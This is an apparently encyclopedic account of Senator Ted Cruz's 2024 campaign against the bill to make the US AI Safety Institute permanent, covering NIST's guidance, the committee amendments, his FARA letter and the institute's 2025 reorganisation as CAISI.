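# Senator Ted Cruz's opposition to the US AI Safety Institute and NIST's AI safety work

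## The AI Safety Institute and the bill to make it permanent, 2023–24

In 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, fought a bipartisan bill that would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. The institute was an office of the Commerce Department that tested advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and drafted voluntary guidance on making them safe. Cruz called it a vehicle for censorship, left-wing policy and the interests of big technology companies. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee that month, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its remit. Much of the dispute was over the powers of the institute and its parent agency, and the content of their guidance.

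### NIST and the order of October 2023

The AI Safety Institute's parent agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, took its present name in 1988 and had about 3,400 employees by late 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Its scientists have set national standards for weights and measures, created a standard for DNA profiling and examined the steel of the World Trade Center. They had also worked on AI long before 2023, including speech recognition in the 1990s and decades of research on bias in facial recognition.

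NIST can publish measurement methods and lists of good practices, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market. Its guidance becomes binding only when a company adopts it as internal policy, a buyer writes it into a contract, or a regulator or legislature makes it part of a rule. Someone can therefore accept that a NIST document is voluntary and still worry about how others will use it.

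President Biden gave NIST most of its AI safety work in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce several pieces of guidance, none of them binding on companies (Federal Register, 2023). They included a document on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to accompany NIST's existing risk framework, benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.

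Section 4.2 did bind companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act and told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", so NIST's voluntary guidance became part of a mandatory scheme. Section 4.2 required only reporting, however, and did not make a model's release depend on the test results.

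The department announced the institute itself the same week. According to U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would sit inside NIST and lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would also develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and work with the UK AI Safety Institute. Section 4.1 does not mention such an office, but the department created it to carry out duties that Biden had assigned to the Commerce Secretary. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer in U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

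### The institute's first year

The institute's main activity was testing, and it could test only what developers agreed to show it. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memorandums of understanding under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, points out that the memorandums were not legally binding. A developer could withdraw, and the institute had no power to block the release of a model that tested badly.

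Two months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce reviewed its progress in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). By then the institute had completed tests of one new advanced model before its release. The consortium set up to support its work had grown to about 280 outside members; Bloomberg Government mentions Stanford University and Meta among them. Biden had also just issued a National Security Memorandum that made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models and allowed it to collaborate with the intelligence agencies. This considerably larger role for an office about a year old also rested on a presidential document.

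The institute's first substantial guidance was a 2024 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, and "dual-use" here means that it could seriously threaten security or public safety, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons. The draft concerns deliberate misuse, and its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, deception, and sexual imagery of children or of real people without their consent.

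The draft sets seven objectives for developers that follow the life of a model. Before building a model, a developer lists the ways someone might misuse it, matching each kind of attacker to a malicious task and the capability it requires. The developer then estimates how much more the planned model would help an attacker than existing tools do, and decides how much risk is too much. The remaining objectives are to protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, check before release that safeguards are adequate, monitor for misuse after release, and disclose some information to the public.

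The institute acknowledged that the underlying science was weak. It warned that inexpensive early tests may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm, and that techniques for judging safeguards were still immature.

The passage on scope may be the most important for the later argument. The U.S. AI Safety Institute excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (fabricated model output presented as fact) from the document, but advised developers to manage those risks using other guidelines, including the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The institute released a second draft in January 2025 after receiving comments from more than 70 outside experts, as it reported in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

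### The risk framework and its Generative AI Profile

The passages Cruz attacked come from a different document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST text excerpted by the legal research site beSpacific in *NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The framework is voluntary, applies to any sector, and divides the handling of AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

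The Generative AI Profile, the companion that Biden had ordered, applies this scheme to systems that produce content. NIST issued the final version under the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The law firm Akin Gump, in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), dates it to 26 July 2024, the same day as the draft on misuse. NIST describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions that an organisation might take against them.

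NIST covers misinformation under "information integrity". Its concern is that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, whether by accident or to deceive. It gives the example of a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly pushed down the stock market. On bias, NIST warns of the "amplification and exacerbation of historical, societal, and systemic biases". It notes that image generators show too few women and racial minorities when users ask for pictures of chief executives or judges, and that language models may work less well in languages other than English. On the environment, it cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from San Francisco to New York, and adds that there is no agreed method for estimating such effects.

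NIST's entry on "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" also bears on the charge of censorship, because it lists "difficulty controlling public exposure to hateful and disparaging or stereotyping content" as a risk. That phrase could reasonably worry a reader who distrusts government involvement in speech.

The first risk on NIST's list is weapons. NIST wrote that studies so far had found that language models gave people trying to make biological weapons little help beyond what a search engine offers, and it recommended continued monitoring. On cybersecurity, it warned that models could already find some software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, and that models were themselves open to attack, for example by someone who tampers with their training data. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

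Misinformation, bias and the environment are more than marginal topics in the Profile, but it also covers nerve agents, hacking, privacy, copyright and child abuse imagery, and NIST could not make anyone follow it. The Profile was also not strictly the institute's document. It lists NIST's AI Innovation Lab as its contact and credits a public working group, whereas the draft on misuse carries the institute's name. The institute was still linked to the Profile, however. Tabassi, the institute's chief technology officer, appears among its contributors, and the U.S. Department of Commerce credited "the U.S. AISI and NIST" jointly with both publications.

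### An office without a statute

An executive decision had created the institute, so another could undo it. A president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office. A commerce secretary can rename an office, shrink it, give it other work or close it, unless a law requires the department to keep it.

In the summer of 2024, MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the Republican Party had just adopted a platform promising to repeal what it called "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order". Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, then told officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation took away the assignment that the institute existed to carry out, but it did not by itself close the institute, because the order had not set it up by name.

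Codifying the institute, or establishing it in statute, would have legally required the department to maintain it, with functions chosen by Congress. Only Congress could then have abolished it. An unfriendly administration could still have picked its director and neglected it, and Congress could still have refused to fund it.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

On 18 April 2024, four senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178), a bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. Its sponsors were Democrats Maria Cantwell of Washington and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, and Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

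The bill gave the head of NIST a year to establish the institute. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, to assist federal agencies in using AI, and to promote voluntary technical standards and innovation by companies of all sizes. Its staff would evaluate models, including by red-teaming, and extend the Risk Management Framework to generative AI. They would also write voluntary guidelines on labelling synthetic content and on preventing AI systems from violating "privacy rights or other rights". The bill would therefore have given the institute a permanent role both in testing dangerous capabilities and in work on the framework that contained the disputed passages.

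The sponsors wrote the bill to rule out coercion. It gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority, and the institute was to assess the effects of AI systems using public information and whatever companies chose to provide.

A second part of the bill concerned testbeds, which are facilities for running rigorous and repeatable tests. NIST would set these up with the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have large computers and long experience of classified work. The testbeds would give priority to AI systems that could mount cyberattacks on their own and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, using classified facilities if necessary. Developers of foundation models could volunteer them for tests, which would cover measures including bias, accuracy and efficacy. According to the U.S. Congress's print of the bill, nothing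 in the testbed section requires anyone to disclose information.

Under the bill, the institute would have consulted a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups at least once a quarter. Its director could have accepted gifts from private sources, subject to ethics rules, but not from foreign governments. Anyone worried about corporate influence would find more to object to in these provisions than in the institute's formal powers. The rest of the bill covered public datasets, prize competitions, an alliance with like-minded governments on AI standards, and a study of federal rules that hold back AI.

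The bill's Republican sponsors presented it as a measure for American competitiveness. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, Young spoke of a "fertile environment for AI innovation", and Blackburn mentioned the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, regulatory barriers and fentanyl detection. By December, the U.S. Congress listed nine backers: four Democrats, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer; four Republicans, with Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds of South Dakota having joined Young and Blackburn; and the independent Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona.

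The bill also had broad support outside Congress. Within a week, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, wrote to the sponsors in its *Letter in Support of the “The Future of AI Innovation Act”* (2024). The free-market R Street Institute's *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation in Federal Government* was favourable, and the centre-right American Action Forum's *Future of AI Innovation* (2024) saw several positive steps but also drawbacks for legislators to address. At the end of July, more than 45 companies and organisations urged the committee leaders to make the institute permanent. Cantwell's side publicised the appeal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as universities, the National Retail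 Federation and groups that campaign on catastrophic risks from AI. They argued that many businesses were holding back from AI because they could not judge its risks, that shared voluntary standards would help, and that without such a body the United States might lose its lead in setting them. Having so many large developers on the list both helped and hurt the appeal, because Cruz would cite big companies' influence as a reason to oppose the institute.

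Some supporters thought the bill too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a signatory that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, compared a later version with a rival House bill in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*. It warned that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably hamper the AI Safety Institute, and that developers might not submit their models for testing.

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where Cantwell, as chair, set the agenda. As ranking member, Cruz led the committee's Republican minority. He could propose amendments but could not keep the bill from coming up, and Cantwell scheduled it for 31 July 2024.

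## Cruz's case against the institute, July to November 2024

Cruz made his case in opening statements at a hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July and at a committee markup (a meeting to amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber) on 31 July, and in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November. He argued that large AI companies were using safety rules to shut out competitors, that officials were using "safety" as cover for policing speech and promoting left-wing policy, and that the Biden administration was copying European regulation. He said all of this would help China overtake the United States. Cruz did not name the AI Safety Institute in either of his prepared July statements, but he attacked it by name in the debate on the bill, as part of a wider attack on Biden's AI order.

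### Regulatory capture

At the markup Cruz accused the AI industry of regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage. In his remarks, which appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their own products. He said their companies place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write frameworks and bills, then applaud when the government creates a bureaucracy to control the supposed danger. In his view, the new rules protect large companies from competition. A senior Republican aide made a similar case to Axios before the meeting, pointing to people who had left technology companies for government jobs.

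Large AI companies backed the bill, but their support does not prove regulatory capture, since they might also want common tests to reassure customers or to head off stricter laws. Cruz's account holds only if the bill would have burdened smaller companies more than the leaders, and it required neither group to submit to testing. The reporting rules in Biden's order were mandatory, but their main threshold was so high that they fell on the largest developers. If the industry was getting its way, it probably benefited more from weak oversight, since developers could decline to submit their models. A stronger institute would address that problem, but Cruz wanted to remove the institute from the bill.

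Cruz anticipated the reply that NIST's guidance was voluntary. In his hearing statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee's Republicans published as *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, he called such guidance "supposedly-optional" and complained that some of the people writing it had recently worked for the companies concerned. He had a point that the guidance was not entirely optional, since Biden had tied companies' mandatory red-team reports to it and legislatures could build it into law. Colorado did so in May 2024, when it let companies cite compliance with NIST's risk framework as part of a legal defence. NIST itself, though, could not penalise a start-up that ignored its advice.

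Cruz also dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical" because nobody had ever seen such damage. That was true in July 2024, but pre-release testing is meant to find dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them. In any case, NIST had left speculative risks from future systems out of its Generative AI Profile.

### Speech and left-wing policy

At the July hearing Cruz said that talk of stopping bias, misinformation or discrimination in AI systems was "code for 'speech police'". At the markup, five days after NIST published the Profile, he singled out three of the risks it lists, according to MeriTalk: misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of historical and social biases. He said the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and people from big technology companies.

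Cruz described the Profile accurately but selectively. He named three of the twelve risks NIST listed, and counting its entry on hateful content brings the total to only four. The charge fits the institute's own draft guidance even less well, because the draft dealt with deliberate misuse and excluded bias. The bill put the institute under NIST's director and gave companies an advisory role through the consortium.

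Cruz went further in his letter to Garland, calling Biden's order a plan to "determine what content Americans can see and share" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also said that the Profile raised the same concerns about misinformation and hate speech that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had used to justify censorship during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic. But the order's sections on NIST's guidance and on company reporting gave officials no power to approve or remove content.

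A narrower version of Cruz's worry is more plausible, because officials can influence what a company permits without ordering anything, particularly if the company hopes to sell to the government or avoid regulation. A federal document that treats misinformation and hateful content as risks could strengthen that influence. But Cruz gave no example of a developer that had changed a model because of NIST's advice.

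### Europe, China and the laws Cruz supported

At the hearing, Cruz said that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one had since become nearly 50% larger, in part because Congress and the Clinton administration had left the early internet alone. He feared that the United States would now adopt a "European model" in which officials manage risks and only large companies can afford to comply.

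The comparison is at most a general argument for light regulation. The two economies differ in many ways, and the EU adopted its AI Act only in May 2024, so the Act cannot explain a gap that opened over three decades. The Act also imposes binding duties on developers, whereas the Cantwell-Young bill before the committee offered them voluntary tests and standards.

Both sides cited competition with China. Cruz told the committee that Beijing was happy to let Congress handicap the American industry. Cantwell warned that China was spending billions to gain an advantage through AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper's account of the meeting, *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). She and Young argued that the institute would help the United States keep its lead. Cruz offered no evidence that voluntary testing had slowed an American developer. China had required security assessments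 of many public generative AI services since August 2023, but in his letter to Garland, Cruz contrasted American plans with China, which he said was building AI systems instead of regulating them.

Cruz did accept that some risks needed a response. At the markup he said Congress could already guard against some of them, "such as cybersecurity vulnerabilities", provided that its laws were "incremental and targeted". His main example was the Take It Down Act, which he had introduced with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would make publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including AI-generated fakes, and require websites to remove such images when a victim notified them. He also praised a bill that gave NIST several AI-related tasks and sought to strengthen American participation in international standards bodies, and he wanted Congress to set a national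 data privacy standard.

Cruz supported the Take It Down Act, which was more coercive than anything in the Cantwell-Young bill, so his position was not simply opposition to regulation. He objected to letting officials decide what a broad subject such as "AI safety" covered when Congress could write a rule against a specific harm. This approach is coherent, but it works best for harms that legislators can already describe. It suits cybersecurity badly, because someone has to test new models to learn what they can do, and the Cantwell-Young bill made tests of AI systems' ability to mount cyberattacks a priority. Cruz did not say in any of the three texts who should do that testing instead.

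### The markup of 31 July

Before the markup, Cruz filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda. The committee had already postponed the meeting several times, and an industry source told Axios that the amendments could take up hours that other senators did not want to spend.

The most ambitious amendment was a substitute that would have replaced the entire text of the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations drawn from Biden's executive order, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or similar documents. Congress would have had to approve any major AI rule from the Commerce Department, and the White House would have had to stop agencies from promoting the idea that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". No other senator co-sponsored it. No vote on it appears in published accounts of the meeting, but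 some of its provisions came up again as separate amendments.

One of these would have rescinded Biden's order, but Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) confirms that it failed. The only available count, 14 votes to 12, comes from Citizen Portal's *Congress debates critical AI regulations amid rising tensions* (2024), a machine-written summary of the meeting video, so it may be wrong. It is plausible, however, because the official record of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) gives the same 14–12 division on a broadband amendment that day, and DLA Piper says the committee defeated Republican amendments mostly along party lines.

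Another amendment would have removed the section that established the AI Safety Institute. A third would have barred the president from regulating or overseeing AI in any way "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress". DLA Piper reports that both failed. The third was so broad that, read literally, it would have bound a future Republican president as well as Biden.

Cruz also proposed an amendment requiring Congress to approve international agreements on AI, including non-binding ones, before they took effect. It would have affected the institute directly, because the United States had signed a memorandum with Britain in April on aligning their methods of testing AI models. Citizen Portal describes the amendment but doesn't say whether it was adopted. The bill's section on international coalitions contains no such general requirement.

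The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. It also approved the Take It Down Act, in a block of mostly uncontroversial measures.

The approved text, which Cantwell reported to the Senate in December, also narrowed the institute's mission to helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It dropped several functions from the original list, including two that were close to the work Cruz had attacked: extending the risk framework to generative AI, and writing guidelines to stop AI systems from violating "privacy rights or other rights". NIST could still have written about bias under its existing authority, but the bill would no longer have specifically assigned the institute to build on the framework that contained the disputed passages.

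### The amendment that passed

Cruz's one clear success was an amendment the committee adopted, which became Section 304 of the bill. It would have required the president to issue a directive through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy within seven days of the bill becoming law. The directive would have prohibited any rule, policy or guidance on AI from any federal agency, not just the institute, that included policies to "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of thirteen listed ideas.

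The first nine concern race and sex in general. They include the idea that one race or sex is inherently superior, that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist, and that meritocracy is racist or sexist. The remaining four deal with AI itself. Under the text printed by the U.S. Congress, agencies could not have recommended that:

- AI "should be designed in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts";
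- developers or users of AI modify input data for the same purpose;
- they carry out "disparate impact or equity impact assessments" before putting a system into use; or
- agencies review input data to make sure the technology meets an agency's own view of "what constitutes bias or misinformation" and takes no position contrary to the government's.

A rule or system has a disparate impact when it disadvantages one group despite formally treating everyone alike. Under the ban, an agency that enforces employment law, for instance, could not have advised employers to check, before using a hiring program, whether it rejected more women than men. The ban covered recommendations and encouragement, so it would have applied to voluntary documents such as NIST's Profile.

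Section 304 restricted federal agencies. It did not limit what a model could produce, and a company could still have tested its own products for bias. Some press accounts misdescribed the amendment. IT Brew (2024), for example, wrote that it barred generative AI from promoting the idea that certain people or the United States are racist.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, wrote on social media that the amendment "guts" Biden's order, the White House budget office's AI guidance to agencies, and any future federal action on AI. The last claim was overstated, since none of the thirteen items prevents an agency from testing whether a model can help build a weapon. But he had grounds for concern, because the ban applied to any guidance that "includes" a forbidden recommendation. One passage on equitable design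 might have made a long document on several subjects unlawful.

Cantwell accepted the amendment rather than have Democrats try to vote it down, as they had with the others. A committee spokesperson told the news site FedScoop that she did so to avoid giving Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric" and delaying the committee. The spokesperson said there would be many opportunities to fix the bill later, and accused Cruz of not wanting to protect consumers from harm. The choice saved time on an agenda of 33 bills and two nominations, but it left the sponsors with a bill that many of its supporters would want to change before it became law.

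Reports differ on how many of Cruz's amendments passed. DLA Piper describes his attempts as unsuccessful, MeriTalk says at least one passed, and Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, says several did. Section 304 shows that DLA Piper's account is incomplete.

Section 305 may explain the higher count. It concerns "temporary fellows", meaning contractors, consultants and other people who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before working on AI under the bill, each would have had to sign a certificate promising not to perform inherently governmental functions. Inspectors general would have audited each year who paid the fellows and what they did. The section closely matches Cruz's complaint about industry staff writing policy, but the printed bill does not show who proposed it. It was a more precise answer to capture than abolishing the institute, because it dealt with outside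 influence while leaving the testing in place.

### The letter to the attorney general

After the November election, which gave Republicans control of the Senate from January, Cruz asked in his letter to Garland whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). FARA requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government or organisation, to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities.

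The occasion was a conference that GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute were hosting in San Francisco that week. Researchers, companies and officials were to discuss safety frameworks for the most advanced models. Cruz also pointed out that GovAI had answered federal requests for comment on AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied policymakers in Washington. He described its American branch as a shell with a "virtual office", and noted that its leaders worked in Britain and most of its directors were foreign citizens.

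He then connected GovAI to the American institute. GovAI belonged to the institute's consortium, and the draft guidance on misuse (NIST AI 800-1) cited GovAI's work several times. Cruz inferred that GovAI had helped to shape a document that companies would have to treat as a regulatory framework, although the guidance was voluntary. The evidence for GovAI's influence was thin, because hundreds of other organisations belonged to the consortium and a citation shows only that the drafters used a piece of research.

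Cruz's legal argument was also uneven. FARA defines "political activities" broadly enough to include attempts to influence federal policy, so GovAI's comments and lobbying could well qualify. Cruz also argued that the exemption for academic and scientific work did not apply, because it covers only those who do nothing else. But a foreign group that tries to influence policy has to register only if it also acts as an agent for someone else abroad, for example under that person's direction or control.

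The letter is unclear on that point. Cruz calls GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent", then concludes that GovAI itself should register. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), understood him to mean that foreign interests controlled the group's American branch. Cruz also mentions GovAI's "research collaborations" with the UK AI Safety Institute, but joint research and a shared conference do not show that the British government directed GovAI's work in Washington.

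Cruz opened the letter by wrongly calling the UK AI Safety Institute Britain's "AI regulator". The institute tested models and did research, but had no power to license a model or fine a developer. Later in the letter, Cruz called it a "state-backed organization" and quoted the British government's description of its task, which was to help people understand the risks of advanced AI and make its governance possible. The mistake matters because Cruz used the conference as his example of European governments moving "to regulate within the United States". The hosts could try to persuade American companies and officials, but they could not impose rules on them.

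Cruz's complaint about Congress's lack of involvement was better founded. The administration had signed the testing memorandum with Britain without explicit direction from Congress and, according to Cruz, had not given Congress a copy. It had also signed an international treaty on AI in September without sending it to the Senate for ratification. Even a supporter of cooperation between the two institutes could have wanted Congress to see the terms.

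In his letter, Cruz asked the Justice Department for any registration records for GovAI, its communications with the group about FARA since January 2023, and its communications with GovAI or foreign counterparts about the department's AI initiative. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* presented the letter as a request for an investigation.

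In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, GovAI said it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department and NIST did not immediately comment. Wiley Rein thought the letter might lead the Justice Department to pay more attention to foreign-funded groups working on AI policy in the coming year. Cruz had set a deadline of 12 December, less than six weeks before Garland and the rest of the Biden administration left office.

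## The bill fails and the institute becomes CAISI, December 2024 to July 2025

By December 2024, the only realistic way to pass the Future of AI Innovation Act before the Congress ended was to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and other senators had increasingly presented the NDAA as the most likely route for AI legislation. Schumer had also spent months discussing an AI package with Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House.

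### How the bill died

Additions to the NDAA usually need wide agreement. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) describes 93 amendments that the leaders of the Armed Services Committee filed in September with the support of both parties, the Senate leadership and the committees responsible for each subject. Cruz was the senior Republican on the committee responsible for the AI bill, so his objection probably counted for more than another senator's. But the bill did have a supporter in the defence negotiations, since Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on Armed Services, co-sponsored it.

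Negotiators published the final NDAA text on 7 December without the bill. Axios reported that the deal between Johnson and Schumer "didn't materialize". The text included military pilot projects using AI and an AI security centre at the National Security Agency. It left out two other measures that many lawmakers wanted, which would have renewed the national quantum research programme and authorised a shared national AI research resource.

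Accounts differ on how responsible Cruz was for the bill's failure. In December, Axios wrote that lawmakers could not add several AI measures to must-pass legislation because of "a few Senate Republican hold-outs, including Cruz", without naming the others. In February 2025, Axios wrote that Cruz "killed the bill". A year later, Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* again described resistance from a few Republicans. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans as a group, saying that after the election they had abandoned more than a year of work.

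The account with several hold-outs fits the evidence better, because a whole package failed, not only the bill Cruz disliked most. Republicans also had a reason to wait after the election, since they would control the Senate within weeks. Still, Cruz is the only opponent Axios named, and he had openly fought the bill since July.

Todd Young, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, said that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection to it". That was an overstatement, since Cruz had given reasons for trying to delete the institute from the bill. But most of those reasons concerned Biden's order and NIST's Generative AI Profile, and Young was willing to compromise on the rest. He told Axios that he would reintroduce the bill in 2025 and was "happy to call it something else".

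Cantwell formally reported the bill to the Senate on 18 December, without a written report explaining the committee's reasoning, and it went onto the Senate calendar as number 725, according to the U.S. Congress. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) shows that the Senate gave the NDAA its final approval the same day. With so little time left, the bill would have needed unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January.

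### An office without protection

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, but the institute survived (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). Its future now depended largely on Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary, who appeared before Cruz's committee on 29 January. Lutnick praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, in which the United States would set standards for the world to follow. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz used the hearing to press Lutnick on radio spectrum.

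Other senators asked Lutnick about NIST in writing. Cantwell asked whether he would support NIST's work on testing AI for reliability and safety, and whether he would work with her, Young and Cruz on a bill to authorise it. He replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) that NIST should ensure American leadership on AI standards and that he would work with all three as they considered legislation. He did not mention safety. Wicker, a sponsor of the institute's bill, evidently also wanted the new president to redirect its work. He asked whether Lutnick would align NIST's work with the Trump administration's vision of American dominance in AI, and Lutnick's full answer in the committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025) was "Yes".

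Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. The following week, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported that the institute's staff had not received invitations to the summit. Days later, Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation.

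Job cuts then threatened the American institute. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was targeting employees across the government who were still on probation, typically their first year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the office was so new. Axios could not establish whether the administration was singling out AI safety or dismissing whoever was easiest to fire.

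In late February, Cruz's spokesman, Christian McMullen, told Axios that the senator supported Trump's actions "to refocus America's critical AI mission". He said Cruz and the committee's Republicans saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". In the same report, people familiar with the matter said that three other Republican senators, Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had resisted gutting NIST. Young held back his bill until he knew what the administration planned.

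The cuts were much smaller than NIST's staff had feared. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them from the semiconductor offices and none of them technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Axios attributed the institute's survival so far to pressure from Congress, general support in the technology industry and its employees' expertise. It also reported that Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed a testing agreement with the institute while Biden was president.

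### New language in March

The institute's work changed before its name did. In early March, NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium. Wired obtained the text and reported the changes in an article that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The agreement also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing the origin of content.

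Cruz had complained about the first of these subjects, but the wording came from Trump's order of 23 January, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and named human flourishing and economic competitiveness among the goals of American policy. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* presents NIST's new agreement as a response to that policy. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, likewise describes a presidential directive on ideological bias reaching government scientists and their partners.

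Conservative groups outside Congress pursued the same complaint. On 7 March Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a Christian legal organisation, requested the institute's Biden-era records containing terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias".

### Lutnick creates CAISI

On 3 June Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit innovators. That evening he described CAISI as a place people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces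 New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

The Washington AI Network said that Trump was closing the institute. But NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that Lutnick was reforming the office, which would stay within NIST. The department's statement gives it several tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
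- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security;
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the spread of foreign systems;
- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems; and
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

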